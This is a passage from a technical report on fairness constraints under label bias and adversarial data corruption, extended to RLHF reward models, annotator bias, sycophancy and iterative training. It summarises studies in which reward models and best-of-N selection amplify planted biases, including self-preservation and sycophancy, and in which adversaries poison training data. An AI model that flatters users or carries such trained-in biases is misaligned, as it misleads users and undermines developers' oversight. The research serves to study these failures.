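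(1 − ε)β₋ ≤ β₊ ≤ (1 + ε)β₋,

r[(1 − ν)β₊ − (1 − ε)β₋] + ε(1 − r) ≥ 0,

r[(1 + ε)β₋ − (1 − ν)β₊] + ε(1 − r) ≥ 0.

The requirement that β₊ be within a relative distance ε of β₋ removes most of what made the original theorem interesting, because positives and negatives have to go missing at nearly the same rate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a bias that mainly removes positives. The paper's chart, drawn for r = 0.2, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, leaves this requirement out and so seems to show that recovery is possible under extreme under-representation. When β₋ is 0.2, the chart allows any β₊ up to 0.46, but the theorem only allows values from 0.19 to 0.21.

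The theorem's limit on wrong labels is looser. If no records are missing, the theorem holds for any ν up to ε/r, which is 25% for the chart's values. A developer would still have to know how robust the best classifier is, and can't learn that from the biased data.

### Which population demographic parity refers to

As the previous section noted, Blum and Stangl measure demographic parity on the surviving records, and Sharma and Deshpande measure it on the original applicants. That is why one paper finds that it fails when records are missing and the other proves that it can succeed. At the first bank, the best classifier accepts half of group B's original applicants, the same share as in group A, but only 300 of the 750 whose records survive, or 40%. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for recovery are

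β₊(1 − η)[1 − 2η − 2r(ν − η)] + β₋η[1 − 2η − 2r(1 − η)] > 0,

β₊η[1 − 2r(1 − ν) − 2η(1 − r)] + β₋(1 − η)[1 − 2η(1 − r)] > 0.

At the first bank the left-hand sides are 0.24 and 0.60, so demographic parity would succeed there. But the proof also averages the errors over the original applicants. To do the same, a bank would have to reweight its surviving records to match the mix of features in the original applications, which it can do only if it kept those applications.

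### Repeated bias

Bias can enter more than once. A bank may train a classifier on biased records, lend according to its decisions, and then use the new records to train the next classifier. Sharma and Deshpande model this as several rounds of Blum and Stangl's bias, whose rates may vary within limits. They conclude that equal opportunity can only recover the best classifier if the number of rounds is below

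log K / log(1/β₋), where K = (1 − 2η)(1 − r) / [(1 − η)r] − η/(1 − η) + 2

and β₋ is the smallest share of negatives that survives any round. For η = 0.2 and r = 0.25, K is 2.25 − 0.25 + 2 = 4. If at least 80% of the negatives survive each round, the limit is 6.2, so recovery would be possible for at most six rounds.

This conflicts with the original theorem. Several rounds of this bias amount to one larger bias of the same kind, and at η = 0.2 and r = 0.25 the equal opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier however large that bias is. Suppose each round removes a fifth of group B's remaining negatives and does nothing else. After ten rounds, 11% of them are left. The left-hand sides of the original inequalities are then 0.64 and 0.42, so the constraint still recovers the best classifier. The mistake appears to be a step in the proof that replaces the range of workable values of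 λ with a narrower, worst-case range. Any value in the narrower range guarantees recovery, but recovery may still be possible when that range is empty.

Repeated rounds of label flipping can defeat the constraint when group B is larger. Suppose r = 0.4 and η = 0.2, no records go missing, and each round flips a fifth of group B's remaining positive labels to negative. The constraint then works for twelve rounds and fails in the thirteenth, when fewer than 6% of group B's truly positive records still have the right label.

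### When the constraint excludes the best classifier

In all of these extensions, the best classifier has to satisfy the constraint on the biased data. If it doesn't, constrained training can't find it, however much data there is.

Flips from negative to positive are enough to cause this. Suppose p = 1/2, η = 0.1, and 20% of group B's true negatives have been recorded as positives. Out of 1,000 people in group B, the upper half has 450 true positives and 50 true negatives, and the lower half has the reverse. After the flips, the upper half has 460 positive labels and the lower half has 140. The best classifier accepts the upper half, so it accepts 460 of the 600 labeled positives, or 77%, compared with 90% in group A. In Sharma and Deshpande's general rule, the acceptance rate among labeled positives is an average of the classifier's acceptance rates among true positives and true negatives,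 weighted by the shares of positive labels that are right and wrong. Here, five sixths of the positive labels are right, so the rate is 5/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 10% ≈ 77%.

If flips only go from negative to positive, equalizing acceptance rates among labeled negatives solves the problem, as in the previous section. If flips go both ways, neither set of labels is clean. When 20% of group B's positives are also recorded as negatives, the best classifier's acceptance rate among labeled positives falls to 74%, and its rate among labeled negatives is also distorted. This noise is random but affects only group B. Ordinary training would still find the best classifier, because most labels in each half of group B are still correct. If the same noise affected both groups, their rates would match again, and the constraint would permit the best classifier.

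Unequal groups cause the same problem even when the data contain no errors. Suppose group B is less creditworthy, so that the best classifier accepts half of group A but only a fifth of group B, with η = 0.2 in both. Out of 1,000 people in group B, it accepts 160 creditworthy people and rejects 160 others who are also creditworthy, so its true positive rate is 50%, compared with 80% in group A. If η were zero, the best classifier would accept every creditworthy person in both groups and would satisfy equal opportunity whatever share of each group it accepted.

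The constraint also fails if the bias depends on a person's features. Other banks presumably prefer strong applications too, so the creditworthy people they attract will mostly come from the upper half. If 60% of the creditworthy people in group B's upper half go elsewhere and nobody else does, 160 creditworthy people remain in the upper half and 100 in the lower half. The best classifier's true positive rate for group B then drops from 80% to 62%.

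The table shows the results for populations of 3,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | True errors, best classifier | True errors, training without a constraint | True errors, training under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank, assumptions hold | 800 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Group B less creditworthy, data accurate | 800 | 800 | 1,088 |
| Group B less creditworthy, same bias as at the first bank | 800 | 920 | 1,138 |
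| Strong applicants from group B missing | 800 | 800 | 944 |
| A fifth of group B's negatives flipped to positive (η = 0.1) | 400 | 400 | 629 |

When group B is less creditworthy and its records are also biased, ordinary training rejects everyone in group B, so a correction seems justified. The equal opportunity constraint gives group B the best rule, but it equalizes the rates by also rejecting three eighths of group A's upper half, and this loss outweighs group B's gain. In the other failures, the constrained classifier treats group A correctly but accepts too many people from group B's lower half.

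A developer can't tell from the records which row applies. In every row, the constrained classifier makes more errors on the biased data than the unconstrained one. Accepting those errors is right at the first bank, but where ordinary training would have succeeded, the constraint only makes the classifier worse.

### Changes in who is in the data

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) work out which distortions a fairness constraint can cancel. In a subpopulation shift, the data contain the wrong proportions of various subgroups but represent each subgroup faithfully. Blum and Stangl's under-representation bias is an example if each combination of group and label is treated as a subgroup. Mislabeling is not a subpopulation shift, because it puts people into the wrong subgroup.

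The theorem assumes that every classifier has the same error rate within each subgroup on the biased data as on the true data, that developers may mix classifiers at random, and that the best classifier satisfies the constraint on the true data. Without this last assumption, as Maity and colleagues point out, the best classifier cannot be recovered. They divide the difference between the true and biased proportions into two parts. One part, however large, does not affect how the permitted classifiers compare with each other, so the constraint cancels it. The best classifier is recovered if and only if the other part is too small to make another permitted classifier look better.

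Equalized odds shows how the cancellation works. A classifier that satisfies it has the same error rates in both groups, so its overall error is

(error rate on positives × share of positives) + (error rate on negatives × share of negatives).

This formula doesn't include the size of each group. Group B could shrink from 25% of the records to 1% without affecting the comparison, as long as the overall shares of positives and negatives stayed the same. If only group B's positives go missing, the overall shares change, though often not by much. At the first bank, the missing records alone would lower the share of true positives from 50% to 47%.

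If the constraint instead requires equal overall error rates, any change in the sizes of the groups cancels, again provided that the best classifier satisfies the constraint. If it doesn't, the constraint may help or hurt, depending on the population where the classifier will be used. Suppose ordinary training gives error rates of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, while constrained training gives 18% for both. The constraint then raises the overall error if the majority makes up more than

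(30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 60%

of the people the classifier will judge. The larger the minority in the real population, the more the constraint helps.

Maity and colleagues also tried equalized odds on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. They left the training data unchanged and rebalanced the test data so that four groups, defined by race and gender, were equally common. The constraint raised accuracy on the rebalanced test data from 63.4% to 65.2%, but lowered it from 66.8% to 66.0% on test data with the original proportions. The researchers chose the balanced population themselves, so the experiment supports the theory about changes in proportions but doesn't show that the original labels were correct.

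### Wrong group labels

Equal opportunity also relies on records of each person's group. Random mistakes in these records need not rule out the best classifier, if a person's other features reveal the true group. Suppose a random tenth of group A's applicants at the first bank are recorded as group B. The best classifier accepts 80% of labeled positives in each true group, so it also accepts 80% in any random mixture of the two, and the constraint still permits it.

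If the recorded group is no more accurate than a coin flip, the constraint stops excluding bad classifiers, because both recorded groups contain the same mixture of people. Rejecting everyone who is truly from group B then lowers the rates for both recorded groups equally, and constrained training returns the same classifier as ordinary training.

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) lists several methods that can recover a fair classifier from wrong group labels, even when an adversary chose them. All of these methods assume that the features and outcome labels are correct, so they don't apply when a bank's loan officers also misjudged the applicants.

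### Adversarial corruption

Konstantinov and Lampert themselves study a much harsher setting. An adversary knows the data, the true distribution and the training method. Each record falls under the adversary's control with probability α, and the adversary can replace its features, group and label with anything. For equal opportunity, let P be the share of the population who are true positives from whichever group has fewer of them. Konstantinov and Lampert prove that, for any training method, there are problems where the adversary has at least an even chance of adding

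α / [2(1 − α)P]

to the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates and, at the same time, adding α/(1 − α) to the error rate. (Both bounds have caps, which don't matter when α is small compared with P.)

At the first bank, P is 12.5% before the bias, so an adversary who controls 1% of the records can add 4 percentage points to the gap. If P were 1%, the same adversary could add about 50 points. Collecting more data doesn't prevent this. The proof constructs two possible worlds that differ only in a few rare cases and have different best classifiers. The adversary plants false records that make the two worlds look identical, so any method must choose badly in at least one of them.

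By a related theorem, the adversary can sometimes create a gap of nearly this size while leaving accuracy at its maximum, so an accuracy check would not reveal the attack even if it used clean data. However, Konstantinov and Lampert show that minimizing errors plus a penalty for unfairness keeps the damage within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum.

Their lower bounds assume that the developer must choose from a fixed set of classifiers. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) also allows randomized versions of those classifiers. With some probability, a randomized classifier ignores the applicant and decides by tossing a weighted coin. Both the probability and the coin's weight can differ between groups. The table shows how far the adversary can then reduce accuracy below that of the best fair classifier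 on the true data. The constant losses assume that group B can be very small.

| Constraint | Extra error the adversary can force |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | A constant, however small α is |
| Calibration of predicted probabilities within each group | At most proportional to α |

An adversary can force a loss proportional to α even without a fairness constraint, so requiring demographic parity makes the model only slightly more vulnerable. If false records make group B's acceptance rate look too high or too low, the developer can randomize a few decisions in group B until its rate matches the other group's. When group B is small, the adversary can shift its rate further, but the correction also affects fewer people.

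With equal opportunity, the adversary only has to distort the rate among labeled positives, which are fewer. Blum and colleagues show that the distortion is at most α / [(1 − α)P + α], where P is now the share of the population who are true positives from the group under attack. For α = 1% and P = 12.5%, this is 7.5 percentage points. The distortion can also be hard to undo. Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of the positives in a small group, and the adversary makes this look like 100%. To bring the rate back to 95%, the classifier would have to find the few records responsible. It may be easier to accept more people from the large group, which causes errors there. In the worst case, group B makes up a share √α of the population. For α = 1%, √α is 10%, although the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

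Under equalized odds, the adversary can manipulate two rates. If group B is small enough, false records can push its best attainable rates to almost any values, and the classifier then has to match them in the large group. Calibration is safer because each group can have its own predictions. This result assumes the developer can change the set of possible predicted probabilities after seeing the corrupted data. It doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions, where equalizing only the share of positives among accepted people lets the adversary cause a constant loss.

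Demographic parity is therefore safer than equal opportunity against an adversary, the reverse of their ranking at the first bank. The bias there removed or mislabeled 350 of 4,000 records, almost 9%, but equal opportunity still recovered the best classifier exactly because the bias followed a simple pattern that left the acceptance rate among labeled positives unchanged. Biased raters are probably less regular than Blum and Stangl's model and less hostile than an adversary. Blum and colleagues leave these intermediate cases to future work. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating α, which some of their methods require, by having a trusted authority verify a small random sample of the data.

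## From labels on people to comparisons of responses

Blum and Stangl's theorem is about classifiers that accept or reject people, while a reward model learns from comparisons of responses. To apply the theorem to comparisons, we have to decide what counts as a positive label and what the groups are. Blum and Stangl don't discuss comparisons, and the derivations below for prompts and annotators are original to this report. The numbers in the running example are invented.

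Suppose a developer collects 10,000 preference pairs, 8,000 for English prompts and 2,000 for Swahili ones. Each pair contains one answer and one refusal. In both languages, 60% of the prompts are harmless questions that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and 40% are risky. Careful annotators prefer the answer in 80% of the harmless pairs and the refusal in 80% of the risky ones. (They don't always choose the same way because some answers are bad and some refusals are helpful.)

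The English raters are careful, but the Swahili raters read Swahili poorly and lean toward the refusal, which is short and looks safe. When a careful annotator would prefer the answer, the Swahili raters skip the pair a quarter of the time, and they wrongly pick the refusal in 40% of the pairs they don't skip.

| Prompts | Careful choices for the answer | Careful choices for the refusal | Recorded for the answer | Recorded for the refusal |
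|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | 3,840 | 960 | 3,840 | 960 |
| English, risky | 640 | 2,560 | 640 | 2,560 |
| Swahili, harmless | 960 | 240 | 432 | 528 |
| Swahili, risky | 160 | 640 | 72 | 688 |

On harmless Swahili prompts, refusals beat answers by 528 comparisons to 432. A reward model that simply fits these records will score refusals above answers for every Swahili prompt.

### A comparison has no natural positive

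Datasets usually store a pair as response 1 and response 2, with a label that shows whether response 1 won. Swapping the two responses flips the label, so whether a pair is labeled positive also depends on the arbitrary order in which the responses were stored. If the order is random, about half of the labels are positive in every group, however biased the raters are. A model that scores responses is also right equally often on the positives and the negatives. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, point out that this symmetry makes equal opportunity and equalized odds equivalent. For the two languages, both constraints would only require the model to agree with the recorded labels equally often in each.

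That requirement does harm here. It excludes the best reward model, which agrees with 80% of the English labels but only 65% of the Swahili ones. A model that always favors refusals in Swahili agrees with 71% of the Swahili labels, the most any model can reach. Constrained training would therefore produce a model that always favors refusals in Swahili and misranks 1,240 English pairs to bring English agreement down to 71% as well.

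The way out is to fix a response type T and ask whether the annotator preferred it. T should be the type that the bias works against, which in this case is answers. The theorem's terms then have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning for preference pairs | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Score the answer above the refusal | |
| p | Share of pairs in which the best reward model scores the answer higher | 0.6 |
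| η | Share of careful choices that go against the best reward model | 0.2 |
| r | Swahili share of all pairs, before any go missing | 0.2 |
| β₊ | Chance that a pair stays in the data if a careful annotator would prefer the answer | 0.75 |
| β₋ | Chance that a pair stays in the data if a careful annotator would prefer the refusal | 1 |
| ν | Chance that the rater picks the refusal in a remaining pair where a careful annotator would prefer the answer | 0.4 |

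Equal opportunity now applies only to pairs whose recorded label favors the answer. Among those pairs, the model has to score the answer higher equally often in each language. The best reward model does so for 3,840 of 4,480 English pairs and 432 of 504 Swahili pairs, or 86% in both languages, so it satisfies the constraint.

If the developer had chosen refusals as T, the best model's rates would have been 73% in English and 57% in Swahili, and the constraint would have excluded it. To choose T, the developer therefore still needs to know which way the raters are biased.

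Research on fair rankings also uses pairwise constraints, but *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) defines groups by the items being compared, as do Narasimhan and colleagues. In their example, a system for students who want cheap food has to rank a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one as reliably as it ranks a cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one. Applied to answers and refusals, this constraint would require a model to be right equally often when the answer should win and when the refusal should. On perfectly clean data, the best English model is right 86% of the time when the answer should win and 73% when the refusal should, so the constraint would rule it out even if no rater were biased. The theorem requires a comparison between languages, with the response type held fixed.

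The constraint excludes pairs in which both responses are answers or both are refusals. If the Swahili raters also misjudge which of two answers is better, fixing the balance between answers and refusals won't correct that.

### When the bias follows the prompt

Languages are item groups, so the reward model can learn one rule for English and another for Swahili. Without a constraint, training would choose a model that favors every Swahili refusal, because that model makes 2,104 errors on the records and the best model makes 2,200. The equal opportunity constraint requires a model that favors every Swahili refusal to favor every English one too, which adds 2,880 errors. The left-hand sides of the theorem's two inequalities are 0.46 and 0.63, so constrained training recovers the best ranking.

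The Swahili labels favor the answer in 45% of the recorded harmless pairs and 9% of the risky ones. As in the bank example, the biased labels give the right order but the wrong cutoff, which the English labels correct.

In lending, η measured how little an application form reveals. For preference pairs, it also reflects how often annotators disagree, which a developer can measure by having two people judge the same pairs. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects. If each annotator independently goes against the best model with probability η, two annotators disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), so these rates correspond to an η of about 0.13 and 0.25. By the formula in the section on the recovery theorem, the constraint could then correct any amount of bias in a group that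 makes up less than 42% or 34% of the pairs, respectively.

Those limits are optimistic because they assume every pair is equally contentious. Real datasets contain near-ties, where η is close to one half, and the guarantee depends on the highest η.

With loans, the assumption that p and η are equal in both groups was a claim about the applicants, but with preference pairs it depends partly on the developer, who chooses the prompts and generates the responses. If the language model writes worse Swahili than English, refusals really should win more often in Swahili, and the constraint will push the reward model toward bad answers.

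A developer could make the groups match by translating the same prompts and responses into both languages. But if people want the same thing in both, the developer can copy the English labels onto the translated pairs and do without the Swahili raters. So the constraint is useful for item groups only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the right choice differs between languages for some pairs, perhaps because the laws differ, but answers should still win equally often overall.

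### When the bias follows the annotator

Now suppose all 10,000 prompts are in English. The developer sends a random fifth of the pairs to a second group of annotators, group B, whose labels have the same bias as the Swahili raters' labels did. Both groups have the same true preferences. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the responses but not who judged them.

In this situation every reward model satisfies equal opportunity. To see why, let q(x) be the share of the pool made up of pairs of kind x, and let π(x) be the chance that a careful annotator prefers the answer in such a pair. Among the pairs that group A labels in favor of the answer, kind x appears in proportion to

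q(x)π(x).

Among the pairs that group B labels in favor of the answer, it appears in proportion to

q(x)π(x)β₊(1 − ν).

The extra factor is the same for every kind of pair, so it cancels when one divides by the total. The two sets of pairs therefore have the same composition. Any model scores the answer higher equally often in both, so the constraint excludes no model. A developer who audits a reward model this way will find equal rates, up to sampling error, however biased group B is.

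Constrained training is then the same as ordinary training on the pooled labels. That ranks the harmless pairs correctly if more of their labels favor the answer than the refusal. For each harmless pair in the original pool, group A contributes a surplus of (1 − r)(1 − 2η) labels for the answer. Group B contributes

r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − ν) − (1 − η)β₊ν − ηβ₋].

The sum of the two is positive exactly when the theorem's inequality about rejecting everybody holds. The same calculation for risky pairs gives the inequality about accepting everybody. So pooled training succeeds under exactly the conditions that constrained training needs for item groups. In both cases a single decision has to fit both groups' labels, because the constraint requires it for languages and the model can't do anything else for annotators. In the example, the pooled labels favor the answer by 4,272 to 1,488 on harmless prompts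 and the refusal by 3,248 to 712 on risky ones, so the ranking is right without any correction.

This is good news for developers who assign comparisons to annotators at random, but if margins vary, pooled training still misranks the close calls. With these rates of bias, it favors the refusal whenever fewer than 55% of careful annotators prefer the answer, so it gets a pair wrong when that share is between 50% and 55%.

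The result also fails if the groups judge different pairs. Narasimhan and colleagues describe video raters who choose what to rate, so sports experts mostly judge sports videos and cooking experts mostly judge cooking shows. The annotator can then be partly inferred from the topic, and the problem is again one of item groups. Something similar happens when people label responses to prompts they wrote themselves. A person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more likely both to ask a question that assumes it and to prefer a response that accepts the assumption. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this practice leads to more sycophantic models than using separate labelers, but they don't test it.

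A developer can also build a reward model that takes the annotator's group as an input. The model can then learn a separate rule for each group, and equal opportunity excludes some models. But if the groups want the same thing, this approach does not improve the ranking. Constrained training would succeed under the same two inequalities as pooled training, which doesn't require a record of who made each judgment. A developer who knows that group A is reliable can also use the scores for group A and ignore the others. The better reason to include the annotator's group is that the groups may want different things.

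### When annotators want different things

Suppose the annotators in group B read well but are more cautious. They prefer the refusal for 55% of harmless prompts, the same rate as in the biased raters' labels. There is then no error to correct, because the claim that answers should win 80% of these comparisons is only group A's opinion.

Forcing the reward model to favor answers equally often for both groups would override group B's caution. That might be reasonable if group B consists of contractors whose views differ from those of the product's users, but it would be hard to defend if group B is the public that will use the product. Either way, the developer is deciding whose preferences count. A developer who pools the labels also decides this, though less visibly, because pooling gives each group influence in proportion to its number of labels.

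Xiao and colleagues object that training can underrepresent minority preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. The two rewards differ by only 0.04, but a model trained to maximize reward without any penalty always gives the majority's response. A KL penalty reduces this effect. If the starting model is evenly split, a KL weight of 0.1 produces a 60 to 40 split, and a weight of 0.01 produces 98 to 2. The trained model reproduces the 51 to 49 split only if the weight is 1.

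The result also depends on the starting model. If it produces one response 99 times as often as the other and people are evenly split between them, training with a KL weight of 1 leaves the ratio at 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. When they sampled two responses to a prompt from Llama-2-7B, an open language model, the model's relative probabilities for them were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Differences in length may partly explain this, since longer texts have much smaller probabilities. This compares two exact texts, so it probably exaggerates the problem for a response type such as refusals, which a model can word in thousands of ways.

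Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the model gives each response with probability proportional to exp(score). Without restrictions, the bonus made one small model produce gibberish, so they applied it only to text to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. The KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

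Matching people's preferences makes sense for one of their examples, in which a restaurant chain chooses between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. It makes less sense for a factual question such as the capital of Australia. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 careful comparisons favored the response that accepted the user's mistake, so a model that matched preferences would accept the mistake a fifth of the time. Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide whether a disagreement reflects taste, which should be preserved, or error, which should be corrected.

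### Why the right ranking is not enough

The theorem is about the number of errors, which depends only on which response has the higher score. Reward models are trained with the logistic loss, which also depends on how far apart the scores are, as does the language model's subsequent training.

For the harmless Swahili prompts, the lead that best fits the records is log(432/528), or −0.20. Equal opportunity requires a positive lead, but the loss rises as the lead moves away from −0.20, so a sufficiently flexible reward model gives the answer a lead just above zero. The correct lead is 1.39. The table shows how each reward model changes the odds of answering at a KL weight of 0.5.

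| Reward model | Lead of the answer, harmless | Lead of the answer, risky | Odds of answering, harmless | Odds of answering, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to careful labels | +1.39 | −1.39 | × 16 | ÷ 16 |
| Swahili, no constraint | −0.20 | −2.26 | × 0.67 | ÷ 91 |
| Swahili, equal opportunity | just above 0 | −2.26 | × 1 | ÷ 91 |
| Pooled annotators | +1.05 | −1.52 | × 8 | ÷ 21 |

With the constraint, the Swahili ranking is perfect, but training does not push the model toward answering harmless Swahili questions. If the starting model refuses half of them, the trained model will too, while English speakers get an answer 94% of the time. Pooling does better because group A's labels enter the same average, but it still halves the push toward harmless answers.

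Shapira and colleagues use a bias statistic to trace sycophancy back to annotators' comparisons. It uses only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The statistic is the log-odds that an annotator prefers the agreeing response, averaged over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, this average equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of corrections.

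The statistic can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the statistic is about −0.09 because the few very bad responses lose by much more than the others win. When the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately true, the statistic can also have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses where it is 0.32 but the actual gap in average scores is −0.07.

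When the KL weight is large, training increases sycophancy on a prompt if agreeing responses have a higher average score than corrections. With a smaller KL weight, the comparison is between averages of exp(score / KL weight), which depend mostly on the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth is an excellent explanation that scores 3. At a KL weight of 2, the averages are 1.6 for agreement and 1.3 for correction, so training increases sycophancy. At 0.5, they are 7 and 41, so training reduces it. The same reward model can therefore make a language model more or less sycophantic, depending on the KL weight.

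Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are by adding a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with three public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

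They then had a separate language model produce N responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others. The language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

These experiments are better evidence of how scores affect behavior than of how annotators affect scores, because they measure reward models and not the labels used to train them. The instructions to agree may also have produced a warmer, more confident style, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for that style could explain some of the gap.

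### When the trained model writes the responses

So far we have assumed a fixed pool of responses, but developers usually generate them with the model they are training. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that this can create a bias even when nobody mislabels anything.

Researchers fine-tuned a language model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave good responses that mentioned "AI", whether or not that was relevant, and poor responses that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model used in place of human annotators, ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%.

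The reward model did not separate quality from the keyword. In new pairs of responses with similar content, it scored the response that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time, although GPT-4.1 itself preferred the response without the keyword in 79% of such cases. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. Best-of-N selection also amplified nine other planted biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

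In the theorem's terms, ν is zero here. The problem resembles an extreme case of under-representation, because good responses without the keyword are so rare that almost no pairs show one winning. Correcting the labels would change nothing. Even a clean reward model doesn't fully solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that preferred responses without the keyword when the content was similar, but best-of-N still selected more and more responses that mentioned AI, because those responses were better.

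Hahm and colleagues planted the link between quality and the keyword deliberately, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share of biased ones from 11% to 33% even when they were only slightly better than the others, but it didn't raise the share when quality was about equal.

The bias also changed from round to round. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new comparisons from the best model so far, added them to the old ones, and retrained from the original model. For three rounds the keyword spread as quickly as before. By the fifth it spread much more slowly, because both responses in most new pairs now mentioned AI and mentioning it no longer made a response more likely to be preferred. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

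Repeatedly retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that standard training leaves out a term for how the language model's current responses affect the next reward model. Without this term, training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those responses can reinforce the mistake. In the paper's simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

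They also used a language model with 1 billion parameters to test a correction that estimates the missing term. On 817 factual questions, the corrected model won 242 comparisons against a model with standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version with access to the true preferences won 440 and lost 256. The labels came from a fixed language model, so the experiment doesn't show how human bias would develop over many rounds.

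The most direct problem for a fairness constraint is that new responses can break the assumption of equal p. In the Swahili example, suppose the developer used equal opportunity in the first round with a KL weight of 0.5, starting from a model that answered half of all prompts. The trained model still answers half of the harmless Swahili prompts but only 1% of the risky ones. If the developer samples two responses to each prompt, half of the harmless Swahili prompts will produce one answer and one refusal, which can then be compared, but only 2% of the risky ones will. In English, 11% of the harmless prompts and 11% of the risky ones will produce such a pair.

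Among pairs that contain one answer and one refusal, the best reward model now favors the answer in 97% of the Swahili pairs and 60% of the English ones. Among those labeled in favor of the answer, the rates are 99% for Swahili and 86% for English. Requiring equal opportunity therefore excludes this reward model in the second round, although the assumptions held in the first. The developer can prevent this by instructing the language model to write one answer and one refusal for every prompt, much as Shapira and colleagues did with agreement and correction. That works only if the language model can write a good response of each type, which the one in Hahm and colleagues' experiment hardly ever did.

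## What comparisons alone cannot reveal about a bias

All the corrections described so far rely on something the developer knows apart from the labels, for example, that the English raters are careful or that the Swahili raters lean toward refusals. Collecting more comparisons cannot replace this knowledge.

### A tilt that everyone shares

Suppose each response has a true value v, and every annotator adds the same tilt b to responses of one type. In the Sydney example, that type is agreement with the user's mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers agreement to the correction with probability

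σ(v(agreement) + b − v(correction)).

The true value of agreement, v(agreement), and the tilt, b, affect choice probabilities only through their sum. If b rises by 1 and v(agreement) falls by 1, every choice keeps the same probability.

If 60% of annotators choose agreement, its fitted lead is log(60/40), or 0.41. The table shows three situations that produce this result. In each row, the true lead and the tilt add up to 0.41, apart from rounding.

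| True lead of agreement | Tilt toward agreement | Share choosing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| +0.41 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | +0.41 | 60% |
| −1.39 | +1.79 | 60% |

Agreement really is better in the first row and much worse in the last. With a million labels, we could estimate the 60% to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but all three rows would still fit perfectly.

The bias cancels when both responses are of the same type. Comparisons can therefore rank corrections against other corrections, and agreeing responses against other agreeing responses, but they can't show how the two groups rank relative to each other.

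Having annotators with different tilts helps only a little. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each annotator a separate tilt toward some visible attribute, such as length. It proves that if shared comparisons link all the annotators, the comparisons determine the differences between the tilts but never their average. If one annotator picks agreement 60% of the time and another picks it 50% of the time on the same pairs, the first leans toward agreement by 0.41 more in log-odds, but both may lean heavily toward it, or the second may not lean at all.

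The same ambiguity arises with real annotators. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset in which four of 227 annotators judged each pair. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Longer answers are sometimes better, and the labels don't show how much of the 0.99 reflects quality. Training with a KL weight of 0.5 should multiply the odds of a long response by about 7 if all of it does, and leave them unchanged if none does. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of how much to attribute to quality a normative decision that the labels don't determine.

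### Asking the same people for more

Annotators can also tell developers more than which response they prefer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies what developers can learn from repeating questions and from offering a "no preference" option. In each row of the next table, 60% of the labels favor agreement.

| What the annotators are like | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives different labels when asked twice | Would choose "no preference" |
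|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks agreement 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick agreement and 40% always pick the correction | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick agreement and 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

If each annotator makes only one forced choice, the three groups look identical. Asking annotators the same question repeatedly shows how much of the disagreement is between people with stable views, and offering the extra option shows how many people have no view. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both methods to measure both quantities.

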